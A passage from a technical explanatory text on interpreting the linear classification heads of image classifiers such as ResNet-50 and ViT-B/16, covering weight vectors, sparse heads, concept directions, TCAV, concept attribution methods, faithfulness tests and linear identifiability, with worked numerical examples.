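|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 999 | 3,097 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 999 | 1,049 |
| Swin Transformer | 1,536 | 1,000 | 999 | 537 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 1,000 | 768 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 with ten classes | 2,048 | 10 | 9 | 2,039 |

The size for the Swin Transformer, a later relative of the vision transformer, comes from *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023). *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) calls it sensible to assume more features than classes, but that assumption does not hold for ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16 × 16 patches). Its heads can respond to every direction in feature space.

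These bounds come from counting alone, and the directions that make a noticeable difference may be even fewer. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes a network whose layers are invertible, so its final features keep all the information in the picture. The researchers trained a new classifier on only the $d$ directions along which those features vary most. On a task with 100 classes, accuracy dropped significantly only when $d$ was 200 or less. A linear classifier for 100 classes needs at most 99 directions, but they need not be the ones with the most variation, which may explain why accuracy had already dropped at 200.

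A direction that has no effect on the scores can still carry information. A ResNet-50 encoder could record whether an image contains grass in one of the 1,049 leftover dimensions, and a probe could read it there perfectly even though the class heads did not use it. Such information does not affect the loss. Zhou and Klindt prove that, for an idealised classifier trained to the optimum, the part of the features lying in directions the heads do not use can vary arbitrarily.

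Even where every direction in feature space affects the class heads' outputs, many small changes barely affect a single score. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studies the highest class probability, which many systems treat as a measure of confidence. For any given picture, only movement along the gradient of this probability changes it to first order. In ViT-B/16, small steps in the other 767 dimensions have no first-order effect, although the gradient's direction differs between pictures.

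They then removed the 512 directions of greatest variation from the features and measured how far the remainder was from those of training pictures correctly assigned to the predicted class. Combining this distance with the highest probability identified errors at least as well as the probability alone in 382 of 385 tests, with the largest gains on naturally unusual photographs. So the features contain signs of error that the highest probability does not reflect. However, the remaining directions are those of low variation, which the heads do not necessarily ignore.

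### Why a weight vector is not a picture of its class

The vector $w_{\text{tiger}}=(2,-1,0)$ gives stripes a weight of 2 and a horse-like body a weight of −1. The second weight is negative because a horse-like body is good evidence for zebra, the closest competing class, so the vector can't be read as a description of tigers alone.

Such entries arise from the gradients used in training. Each training picture of class $c$ adds a multiple of $(1-p_c)h$ to $w_c$, and each picture of another class subtracts a multiple of $p_c h$. Apart from its random start and any penalty on size, the weight vector after training is therefore a weighted sum of features from pictures of class $c$ minus a weighted sum of features from the other pictures. The pictures for which $p_c$ was most wrong count most. If the picture with features $(1.5,1,4)$ shows a zebra, one training step adds 0.14 times those features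 to the zebra vector and subtracts 0.12 times them from the tiger vector and 0.03 times them from the horse vector, each multiplied by the same small step size. This lowers the tiger vector's entry for horse-like bodies, even though the picture contains no tiger.

ResNet-50's features are never negative, so a class weight vector with even one negative entry cannot be the feature vector of any image. This may be partly why the researchers who translated class weight vectors into CLIP's space had to adjust them first.

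*Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) finds that weight vectors work well as prototypes: one can drop the biases and choose the class whose weight vector has the highest cosine with the features. The paper explains this by neural collapse, a state late in training in which each weight vector lines up with the average features of its class. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* also found that the features of most training images align closely with one of the weight vectors. But the theory of neural collapse measures each class average relative to the average over all classes, so even a perfectly aligned weight vector represents how a class differs from the rest. Such a prototype helps tell classes apart but would omit any property that all the classes share.

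### Sparse heads

Even someone who reads weights as comparisons faces 2,048 of them per class in ResNet-50. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, proposed keeping the encoder and fitting a new linear layer in which most weights are exactly zero. They added the elastic net penalty to the fitting error, where $\beta$ is the list of weights:

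$$\lambda\Big(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big)$$

The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pushes small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones, so weights that contribute little end up at zero. Increasing $\lambda$ gives a series of increasingly sparse heads, and the user picks one. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues found accurate heads with only about 20 features per class. The sparse head they tested reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the ordinary dense head.

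They also tested how much each head depends on its largest weights. With only the ten largest weights for each class, the dense head's accuracy fell to 58.5%. Without those ten, it was still 55.2%, so the ten features were neither sufficient to reproduce the head's answers nor necessary for them. The sparse head's accuracy was 69.8% with only its top ten weights and 10.8% without them.

A further experiment tested whether people could use this information. Annotators saw visualisations of five features that the model used for a class, together with their weights but without the class name. They then chose which of three pictures they thought the model would give the highest probability for that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse head and 36% for the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that sparsity makes a model easier to predict, but the sparse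 head is a new classifier built on the old encoder, and the original dense head may rely on quite different features.

Shift invariance also makes a sparse head harder to interpret. The absolute-value penalty selects the equivalent version with the smallest total absolute weight, which in the three-class example is $(0,0,0)$ for zebra, $(-3,1,0)$ for horse and $(0,-2,0)$ for tiger. Zebra becomes the default answer because all its weights are zero, and the evidence for it appears only as negative weights for horse and tiger. This problem is probably smaller with a thousand classes, since most classes have little to do with any given feature and zero is a natural weight for them.

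A newer method goes further and allows only weights of 0 and 1. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives every class exactly five features from a shared pool of 50, with no bias, so a logit is the sum of five features. Starting from a trained dense model, it solves an optimisation problem that selects the 50 features and assigns them to classes. The optimisation favours features that correlate with their assigned classes and differ from one another, and no two classes may have the same five. QPM then fixes the assignment and retrains the encoder to suit it.

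On ImageNet this reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the dense ResNet-50. The solver from Wong and colleagues reached only 58.0% when limited to five features per class. It left the encoder unchanged, so the comparison suggests that such a severe restriction works only if the features can adapt.

Comparing classes becomes easy. If two classes share four of their five features, $w_c-w_k$ has a single 1 and a single −1, and the boundary lies where the two remaining features are equal. Norrenbrock and colleagues show this with Rottweiler and Doberman, which their model distinguishes only by head features. As expected, it mistook a Doberman whose head was out of view for a Rottweiler. Raising all 50 features by the same amount adds the same total to every logit, so this direction has no effect on the prediction and $S$ has at most 49 dimensions.

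Features can still be hard to interpret when the weights are easy to read. If 1,000 classes each use five features from a shared set of 50, each feature serves 100 classes on average, and people would struggle to name one property that matters equally to all of them. *CHiQPM* (2025) extended the model to return a set of related classes instead of a single answer, but it was still unclear what each feature detects.

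Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, tested this by training a QPM on a mixture of bird species and car models, which should have little in common except colour. The model used many of its features for both birds and cars. The researchers grouped the pictures by which units inside the encoder were active when a feature responded, then split the feature into one concept per group. Every shared feature split cleanly into bird concepts and car concepts, although the method never used the labels "bird" and "car". They chose this easy case so that the right answer would be obvious.

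On ImageNet, where the true concepts behind each feature are unknown, the benefit was measured with prediction sets, which are lists of classes long enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. At a rate of 88%, the split model's lists were only 66% as long as the original model's, because a feature triggered by one concept no longer raised the scores of classes that depended on another. The groups need not match anything people have words for. The split model's head is also no longer linear, because it determines which of a feature's concepts is present by checking which class has the highest logit. As a result, the same step in feature space no longer changes a score by the same amount for every image.

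## What a concept direction does to class scores

As noted earlier, a given step in feature space changes the score from a linear head by the same amount for every image. To see why, suppose we add $t$ units of a vector $v$ to the features of an image $x$. The logit of class $c$ becomes

$$w_c\cdot\big(h(x)+tv\big)+b_c=\underbrace{w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c}_{\text{old logit}}+t\,(w_c\cdot v)$$

Adding $tv$ to the encoding $h(x)$ changes the logit for class $c$ by $t(w_c\cdot v)$. This change depends on the head, the direction and the length of the step, but not on the image, because $h(x)$ appears only in the original logit. The factor $w_c\cdot v$ is the directional derivative of the logit along $v$, which is constant for a linear head.

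The three-class example above has the weight vectors $(2,1,0)$ for zebra, $(-1,2,0)$ for horse and $(2,-1,0)$ for tiger. Adding one unit of stripes, $v=(1,0,0)$, raises the zebra logit by 2 whether the picture shows a zebra or an empty field.

With a non-linear head, the same step along a concept direction can raise a class score for one image and lower it for another. For $g(z)=z_1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z_2)$, raising $z_1$ by 0.5 raises the score by 0.5 at $z=(1,2)$ but lowers it by 0.5 at $z=(2,1)$.

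### Probabilities still depend on the image

Even with a linear head, only the logits respond uniformly. Differentiating the softmax along $v$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial t}=p_c\Big(w_c\cdot v-\sum_k p_k\,(w_k\cdot v)\Big)$$

so a step raises the probability of class $c$ only if it helps class $c$ more than it helps the average class, with each class weighted by its current probability. One unit of horse-like body, $(0,1,0)$, adds 1 to the zebra logit, 2 to the horse logit and −1 to the tiger logit. For the picture with features $(1.5,1,4)$, where tiger is the main rival, the probability of zebra rises from 0.86 to 0.91. For a picture with features $(-1,1,0)$, which the classifier takes for a horse, the same step lowers the probability of zebra from 0.018 to 0.007.

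In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) measure a concept's influence on a class with RCAV, which moves the features along the concept direction and records whether the class's probability rises or falls. The score runs from −1 to 1, and they interpret a value near zero as inconsistent use of the concept. With a linear head, the score can also be near zero when the direction raises the class's logit in every image, because the rival classes differ between images.

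The size of $w_c\cdot v$ also needs careful interpretation. Even when $v$ has length 1, a unit step may be tiny compared with ordinary differences between pictures, or so large that no real picture would produce the resulting features, and the formula gives a number in either case.

### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues, who introduced concept activation vectors, did not report the directional derivative itself. Their score, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), is the fraction of a class's pictures for which the derivative is positive:

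$$\mathrm{TCAV}_c(v)=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_c:\nabla g_c(h(x))\cdot v>0\}\big|}{|X_c|}$$

Here $X_c$ is a set of pictures of class $c$, and $\nabla g_c$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the features. At an early layer, a score of 0.8 means a small step towards the concept raises the logit for 80% of the pictures.

For a linear head, the gradient of the class logit is $w_c$ at every point, so the derivative along a concept direction $v$ is $w_c\cdot v$ for every image. The score is 1 if this derivative is positive and 0 otherwise. A direction that adds 0.001 to the logit per unit therefore gets the same score as one that adds 50. A random direction also scores either 0 or 1. Averaging the scores from several concept vectors shows how stable the sign is, but not how strong the effect is.

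This is a practical problem because several methods use TCAV to rank concepts. Fel and colleagues name ACE and ICE as examples. If ICE uses the last feature maps of a ResNet-50, where the heads are still linear, every concept gets a TCAV score of either 0 or 1.

Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, as we saw, but it can flip the sign of $w_c\cdot v$ and so reverse the TCAV score. If we add $(-3,0,0)$ to the three weight vectors, zebra's becomes $(-1,1,0)$, and its TCAV score for stripes drops from 1 to 0. The difference $(w_c-w_k)\cdot v$ avoids both problems, because it keeps the size of the effect and doesn't change when we add the same vector to every class's weights.

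### Dividing a logit among concepts

The derivative describes a change that somebody might make to the features. People usually want to know something else, namely how much each concept contributed to the score that a particular picture actually got. For this we need a concept dictionary, a set of directions $v_1,\dots,v_m$ whose weighted sum approximates the feature vector:

$$h(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i(x)\,v_i+r(x)$$

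The number $u_i(x)$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the picture, and $r(x)$ is the residual, the part that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Taking the inner product with $w_c$ and adding the bias gives

$$s_c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i(x)\,(w_c\cdot v_i)+w_c\cdot r(x)+b_c$$

Each concept contributes its amount times its effect per unit to the class score. The equation holds exactly for any directions and amounts, because the residual includes whatever the concepts don't account for.

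The picture with features $(1.5,1,4)$ has a zebra logit of 4. Two dictionaries divide it up as follows:

| Dictionary | Concept | Direction | Amount | Effect per unit on zebra | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stripes | $(1,0,0)$ | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| A | horse shape | $(0,1,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | stripes | $(1,0,0)$ | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | horse shape | $(0.6,0.8,0)$ | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |

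In both dictionaries the residual is $(0,0,4)$, which adds nothing to the zebra score, so the concept contributions add up to exactly 4 in each. But most of the score comes from stripes under A and from shape under B.

The two dictionaries have the same direction for stripes, with the same effect of 2 per unit. The contribution of stripes is still half as large in B, because B's slanted direction already covers part of the first feature and leaves less of it for stripes. So a concept's contribution depends on the other directions in the dictionary as well as its own. In larger spaces too, applying any invertible mixing to the directions and its inverse to the amounts gives another decomposition with the same residual and total.

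We therefore can't use exactness to choose between the accounts. We would have to find out whether features move along $(0,1,0)$ or $(0.6,0.8,0)$ when an animal becomes more horse-shaped, and the head's weights contain no information about that.

### The residual

The residual in the example has 91% of the length of the feature vector but adds nothing to the zebra or tiger logit. A much shorter residual can account for the whole difference between two logits. Suppose that dictionary C contains stripes, $(1,0,0)$, and grass, $(0,0,1)$. It reproduces $(1.5,0,4)$ and leaves the residual $(0,1,0)$, which has only 5% of the squared length of the feature vector, so the dictionary is excellent by the usual measures of reconstruction. Stripes add 3 to both the zebra and tiger logits, and grass adds nothing to either. The residual adds 1 to the zebra logit and subtracts 1 from the tiger logit, which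 produces zebra's entire lead of 2.

The general bound is $|w_c\cdot r|\le\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert$, so a short residual can change any one logit only by a limited amount. That can still be enough to change the predicted class when two classes have close scores.

In practice the residuals are large. Fel and colleagues applied three standard dictionary-learning methods to the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, one ImageNet class at a time. The relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for principal component analysis, 0.57 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.66 for K-means clustering. For MobileNetV2, a smaller network, it was between 0.73 and 0.84. These errors don't measure how much of the logits is lost, because the residuals may not lie in directions that the heads use. Reports of concept contributions should therefore include $w_c\cdot r$ for each class in question, which takes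 one extra inner product per class.

### Attribution methods on a linear head

An attribution method assigns each input of a network a share in the output. Researchers developed such methods for pixels, and Fel and colleagues apply them to concept amounts instead. They feed the head the reconstruction $\sum_i u_iv_i$ in place of the real features and ask how the class score responds to each $u_i$. When the head is linear, most of the methods reduce to simple formulas. For dictionary A and the zebra logit they give:

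| Method | What it computes | Stripes | Horse shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Input | amount times gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | amount times the average gradient on the way up from zero | 3 | 1 |
| Occlusion | fall in the logit when the amount becomes zero | 3 | 1 |
| RISE | average logit when this concept stays and random factors shrink the others | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Saliency | gradient | 2 | 1 |
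| SmoothGrad | average gradient over noisy copies | 2 | 1 |
| VarGrad | variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 0 | 0 |
| Sobol index | share of the logit's variance when random factors shrink all the concepts | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Gradient Input, Occlusion and the usual form of Integrated Gradients return exactly $u_i(w_c\cdot v_i)$, the contribution in the accounting identity. Fel and colleagues derive an extra factor of ½ for Integrated Gradients, which doesn't change the ranking. RISE returns half the contribution plus a constant. Saliency and SmoothGrad leave out the amount $u_i$, so they would give a concept the same importance whether or not a picture contains it. In dictionary B, they would give stripes and horse shape equal importance. VarGrad is useless here because a constant gradient has no variance.

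The Sobol index, which the CRAFT method uses, equals the squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions. Squaring removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the zebra logit by 3 gets the same index as one that raises it by 3.

To compare attribution methods, Fel and colleagues adapt three tests from work on pixels:

- **C-Deletion** sets the concept amounts to zero one after another, most important first, and records the logit each time. A lower curve is better.
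- **C-Insertion** starts with all amounts at zero and brings the concepts back, most important first. A higher curve is better.
- **C-μFidelity** removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size, and correlates the fall in the logit with the total importance of the removed concepts. The best possible value is 1.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that, in the penultimate layer, any method that ranks concepts by $u_i(w_c\cdot v_i)$ achieves the best possible C-Deletion and C-Insertion results. Gradient Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all do this. The published proof uses matroids, a tool from combinatorics, but there is a simpler way to see why the result holds. With a linear head, the logit after any deletions is the sum of the remaining contributions, so removing the largest contribution first lowers it fastest. In dictionary A, deleting stripes first takes the logit from 4 to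 1 to 0, while deleting horse shape first takes it from 4 to 3 to 0.

Theorem 3.2 shows that the same four methods also reach a correlation of 1 on C-μFidelity. This holds for every importance score of the form $a\,u_i(w_c\cdot v_i)+b$ with positive $a$. The constant $b$ doesn't affect the correlation because all the removed sets have the same size, so it shifts each total by the same amount.

These theorems show how to rank the concepts in a given dictionary, but they do not help in choosing the dictionary. The four methods are just as optimal for dictionary B, where the best order deletes horse shape first and lowers the logit from 4 to 1.5 and then to 0. The theorems also assume there is no residual, because the head receives only the reconstruction. With dictionary C, the zebra logit starts at 3, tied with tiger, and the methods still count as optimal although the score they divide up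 is not the classifier's actual output.

### Measurements at four depths of ResNet-50

Fel and colleagues also ran these tests at earlier layers, where no such guarantee exists. They cut ResNet-50 after each of its four groups of blocks, learned dictionaries for ten ImageNet classes from 16,000 images per class, and scored eight attribution methods at each cut. The average scores across the eight methods were better on all three tests for cuts towards the end of the network. The dictionaries also tended to do best at the last layer on measures such as reconstruction error and stability across different subsets of the images.

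The attribution result is what one would expect from the algebra. Under a linear head, concepts don't interact, so one number per concept is enough to predict the effect of any deletion. Under a non-linear head, removing stripes may change the class score only if the horse shape is still there, and no single number can capture that. The trend is a good reason to trust contributions computed at the last layer more than those computed earlier. It is a weaker reason to look for concepts in the last layer, since an earlier layer might represent stripes more cleanly but be harder to score.

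### The case against deletion tests

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), argue that deletion tests do not properly measure faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model's computation. They object that nobody knows how to delete a concept. Setting its amount to zero is meant to remove that concept and leave the others alone, but nothing guarantees this. In dictionary B, for example, deleting horse shape subtracts $(0.75,1,0)$ from the features, which also removes half of the stripes feature.

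They also object that deletion can produce inputs or features unlike any that occurred in training, and that a highly non-linear model behaves unpredictably on these. This is a serious problem for tests that grey out parts of a picture, as the test for ACE does, and for tests at early layers. It matters much less for deletions just before a linear head, because the head applies the same formula to unusual features as to ordinary ones.

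Their alternative, called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), tries to predict the classifier's output from the explanation alone. Most methods give each class a set of concepts, and each concept an importance. SURF multiplies the amount of each concept in the picture by its importance and adds up the products:

$$\hat s_c(x)=\sum_{k}\alpha_{c,k}\,u_{c,k}(x)$$

This formula is the accounting identity without the residual or bias, and with $\alpha_{c,k}$ in place of $w_c\cdot v_k$. It has no trainable parameters. Kumar and Ahuja want it to be this simple because it represents the calculation that a reader of the explanation would have to do in their head.

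They then compare $\hat s_c$ with the real logits for all classes, using two error measures. The first is the average absolute difference between the logits. The second converts both sets of logits into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 when the probabilities agree perfectly and 1 when the two sets assign probability to entirely different classes. Both measures are useful because errors on unlikely classes barely change the probabilities, and averaging over all the logits dilutes an error on the predicted class.

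To check the measure itself, they used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, and three explanations whose order of merit they knew in advance. The best one consisted of the head's own weight vectors. They spoiled it first by randomising the importances and then by randomising the directions as well. The table gives the error in the probabilities for SURF and for two older tests, from the papers on ICE and ConceptSHAP:

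| Explanation | SURF | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| the head's own weight vectors | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| random importances and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Neither older test uses the importances, so randomizing them changes neither score. ConceptSHAP's test, which trains a small network to rebuild the features from the concept amounts, even gives the fully random explanation the best score of the three. Agreement on the top class is also a poor measure of an explanation, because SURF's formula with random importances still gave the same top class as the classifier for 97.5% of the pictures.

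Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods on the same classifier, with five concepts for each class:

| Method | Error in logits | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
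| sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

For comparison, the fully random explanation had errors of 3.17 and 0.883. By this measure, the logits from four of the seven methods are no better than random. Even the best method, the sparse autoencoder, puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. When the task was to estimate people's ages from photographs, its estimates differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average.

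As concepts were added, MCD and HU-MCD, which use subspaces of several dimensions instead of single directions, improved steadily and then levelled off. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes. First, most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from pictures of that class, so the zebra concepts fit a picture of a vase badly and predict its zebra logit badly. Second, three of the methods (ICE, MCD and HU-MCD) account for the full logit only by including a residual, which can't be shown to the user because it has no interpretation.

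By these numbers, the explanations are poor summaries of the whole classifier, but the test is too harsh on some of the methods. CRAFT's concepts for zebra are meant to explain why the classifier labels pictures of zebras "zebra", and SURF also scores them on what they predict for vases. Units may also matter, because a Sobol index is a share of variance and not an effect on a logit. Multiplying it by a concept amount need not give a value on the scale of a logit. This could partly explain why CRAFT agrees with the classifier on the top class 90.6% of the time but has such a large error in the probabilities.

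A good SURF score also doesn't establish what the concepts mean. The explanation with a perfect score consists of class weight vectors, which, as we saw, do not depict their classes, let alone human concepts. Dictionaries A and B would both score perfectly on the zebra picture with $w_c\cdot v_k$ as the importances.

### Contributions in real photographs

Fel and colleagues group a class's pictures by the concept that contributed most at the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. For the class "lemon", a concept they describe as the texture of the peel contributed most in 90% of the pictures. When "a pile of round, yellow objects" contributed most, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. The contributions also suggest that the classifier mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel texture, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

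A contribution can also measure how a picture differs from the average of its class. Let $\mu_c$ be the average features of the pictures of class $c$, and let $v_1,\dots,v_D$ be their principal components, which are orthogonal unit vectors in order of how much the pictures vary along them. Then

$$s_c(x)=\big(w_c\cdot\mu_c+b_c\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{D}(w_c\cdot v_i)\,\big(v_i\cdot(h(x)-\mu_c)\big)$$

With all $D$ components there is no residual. Weighting by the head matters because the components along which the features vary most may not contribute most to the score. If zebra pictures vary most in the third feature of our example, the first component is $(0,0,1)$ and contributes nothing to the score. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus and colleagues use class-wise principal components weighted by the head to search ImageNet for spurious features, which are properties that raise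 the score of a class without belonging to the class. This method misses any property that all pictures of a class have to the same degree. If every zebra picture had the same amount of stripes, no component with any variation would point along stripes, and their contribution would be counted in the average.

Doumanoglou and colleagues go further and show where in a picture each contribution comes from. They work on the feature map before average pooling and have two vectors for each concept, one for reading its amount at a position and one, $\hat s_i$, along which the features move when the amount changes. The contribution of concept $i$ at position $p$ is

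$$(w_c\cdot\hat s_i)\,\big(u_i(p)-u_i^{0}(p)\big)$$

where $u_i^0(p)$ is the amount in an artificial baseline at which every concept detector is undecided. The values for one concept form a grid called a concept contribution map. It differs from a class activation map in that it splits the local score by concept as well as by position. A region can be bright because it contains something that favours the class or because it lacks something that counts against it.

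In the main example, a ResNet-18 trained on scenes correctly labels a photograph "baseball field", with a logit of 19.7. The baseline has a logit of 0.0003, and 0.28 remains unexplained. The largest positive contributions come from the concepts "batter's box" and "baseball stadium" and from the absence of "train" and "forest road".

The small residual is weak evidence for the concepts, because Doumanoglou and colleagues used 512 directions in a space of 512 dimensions, and any 512 independent directions can reproduce every feature vector exactly. They also added a correction because the training that finds the directions had not fully converged. The correction reverses the sign of several contributions, including those of "sky", "wall", "airplane" and "train". The place of "train" among the strongest reasons for "baseball field" therefore depends on the correction.

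The choice of baseline also affects how much each concept contributes to the logit. In dictionary A, a baseline with one unit of stripes and one of horse shape has a zebra logit of 3. The remaining 1 comes entirely from the extra half unit of stripes. Horse shape contributes nothing, although it contributed 1 when the baseline was zero.

The same inner products can explain a probe instead of a class head. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a linear probe to detect blonde hair from CLIP features of celebrity photographs and ranked the directions of two dictionaries by their inner product with the probe's weight vector. For their own dictionary, the top names included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which fits the known correlation between blonde hair and women in that dataset. For a standard sparse autoencoder,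 they included "cactus" and "heron". The paper attributes these names to the naming step, which compares each direction with the CLIP vectors of words, because few directions in the standard dictionary respond to both pictures and text. The ranking also ignores how much of each direction the photographs contain, so a direction can rank near the top even if hardly any photograph contains it.

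## What training with linear heads does to the encoder

Training adjusts the encoder and the linear heads together. Since the heads can only take weighted sums of the encoder's features, the encoder must supply features from which such sums produce good scores. This is the best available explanation of why a classifier might lay out concepts along directions, but it leaves much unexplained, including the lengths and angles of those directions.

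### What the loss cannot fix

Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the class weight vectors, and let $A$ be any invertible matrix. Suppose we replace every feature vector $h(x)$ with $Ah(x)$ and the weights $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The scores are the same as before:

$$(WA^{-1})\,(A\,h(x))+b=W\,h(x)+b$$

The probabilities and the cross-entropy loss are therefore also the same, and the loss favors neither version. A direction $v$ in the old feature space becomes $Av$ in the new one, and its effect on each class score, $w_c\cdot v$, doesn't change.

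Lengths and angles do change. The example below uses the first two features of the running example, with the second multiplied by 10. The two directions are stripes and the slanted horse-shape direction from dictionary B.

| | Original features | Second feature times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| stripes direction | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| horse-shape direction | $(0.6,0.8)$ | $(0.6,8)$ |
| cosine between them | 0.60 | 0.07 |
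| zebra weight vector | $(2,1)$ | $(2,0.1)$ |
| effect of horse shape on the zebra score | 2 | 2 |

The two classifiers give identical answers to every picture, but someone might conclude from the first version that the network represents stripes and horse shape as related concepts, and from the second that it represents them as nearly independent. A change of coordinates can even remove exact orthogonality. For example, replacing $(z_1,z_2)$ with $(z_1+z_2,\,z_2)$ turns the perpendicular directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are 45° apart.

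In practice, training narrows the choice of encoder somewhat. A penalty on large weights favours some versions over others, and a final ReLU rules out any mixing that would make a feature negative. Neither condition is defined in terms of concepts, but together they can sometimes separate concepts.

A linear head does rule out non-linear distortions of the features, because it can undo only linear ones. Suppose the encoder output the cube of the second feature. Horse-like bodies of 1, 2 and 3 units used to add 1, 2 and 3 to the zebra score, but the feature's values would now be 1, 8 and 27, and no single weight turns those numbers back into 1, 2 and 3. A non-linear head could take the cube root, so with such a head the encoder could distort its features in any reversible way.

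### Two classifiers that agree

This argument starts from one classifier and changes it. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved a kind of converse about two separately trained classifiers. If both give the same probabilities for every picture, then under one condition their features are related by an invertible matrix. Statisticians call such features identifiable up to a linear map.

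The running example, reduced to two features, shows why. For a picture with features $(1.5,1)$, the log-odds of zebra against tiger are 2 and those of zebra against horse are 3.5. Given the class weights, these two numbers determine the features, because

$$2h_2=2,\qquad 3h_1-h_2=3.5$$

has only one solution, $h_1=1.5$ and $h_2=1$. A second classifier with the same probabilities has the same two log-odds but possibly other weights, so its features solve another pair of linear equations with the same right-hand sides. For the rescaled version in the table, the equations are $0.2h_2=2$ and $3h_1-0.1h_2=3.5$, which give $(1.5,10)$.

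In general, let $h$ and $h'$ be the two encoders, with $D$ features each, and leave the biases aside. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds for every pair of classes:

$$(w'_c-w'_k)\cdot h'(x)=(w_c-w_k)\cdot h(x)$$

We can choose $D$ pairs of classes and put their weight differences into the columns of two matrices, $L'$ and $L$. Then $L'^{\top}h'(x)=L^{\top}h(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible, $h'(x)=(L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}h(x)$. The matrix multiplying $h(x)$ is the same for every picture.

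The condition is that the differences are independent, which requires at least $D+1$ classes. ResNet-50 would need 2,049 classes but has 1,000, so two ResNet-50s could output identical probabilities even if no matrix maps one's features to the other's. For ResNet-50, the argument therefore covers only the part of the features in the score-relevant subspace. ViT-B/16 has enough classes because it has only 768 features.

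Roeder and colleagues checked the result on an artificial task with two features and 18 classes, using labels from a network of the same design. They trained two networks from different random starts and compared their features using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of vectors correlate best. The correlation reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They also trained networks to match the top of a small photograph to its bottom, and found that similarity rose with more training, more data and wider networks. Across four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the last layers were more alike than earlier layers. They did not test ordinary classifiers on real photographs.

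Agreement between networks doesn't show that their features correspond to anything outside the networks. Two encoders could mix stripes, grass and camera angle together in the same way, and the features of each would still be a linear map of the other's. To connect the features to the outside world, we also need a description of where the pictures come from.

### Adding the factors behind the picture

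Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that each picture comes from a list of hidden factors $z$, such as the amount of stripes or the size of the animal, and that an unknown function $G$ turns these factors into pixels, $x=G(z)$. The function can be arbitrarily complicated, but it must be continuous, and different factor values must give different pictures.

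In their model the class comes first. Each class has a vector $v_c$ of length 1, and the factors of its pictures scatter around that vector on a sphere, with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa\,v_c\cdot z}$. The larger $\kappa$ is, the closer the pictures of a class lie to its centre. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a class given the factors:

$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{e^{\kappa\,v_c\cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{\kappa\,v_k\cdot z}}$$

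This is the softmax of a linear function of $z$, so the true probabilities have the form that a linear head would produce given the factors as input.

Zhou and Klindt later started from that form, assuming that $p(y\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}(W^*z)$ for some true weight matrix $W^*$. They assume this both when the class produces the factors, as when someone decides to draw a 7, and when the factors produce the label, as when an annotator looks at a photograph. Their proof also assumes a flexible, continuous encoder and training that reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

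1. The average loss is the sum of the unavoidable uncertainty about the labels and a measure of how far the predicted probabilities lie from the true ones. The second term is zero only when the two agree.
2. With enough features, the second term can reach zero. The picture contains all the information about $z$, so a flexible encoder can compute whatever linear function of $z$ the heads need. Every best solution therefore matches the true probabilities.
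3. Equal probabilities have equal log-ratios, so for every pair of classes $(w_c-w_k)\cdot h(x)=(w^*_c-w^*_k)\cdot z$.
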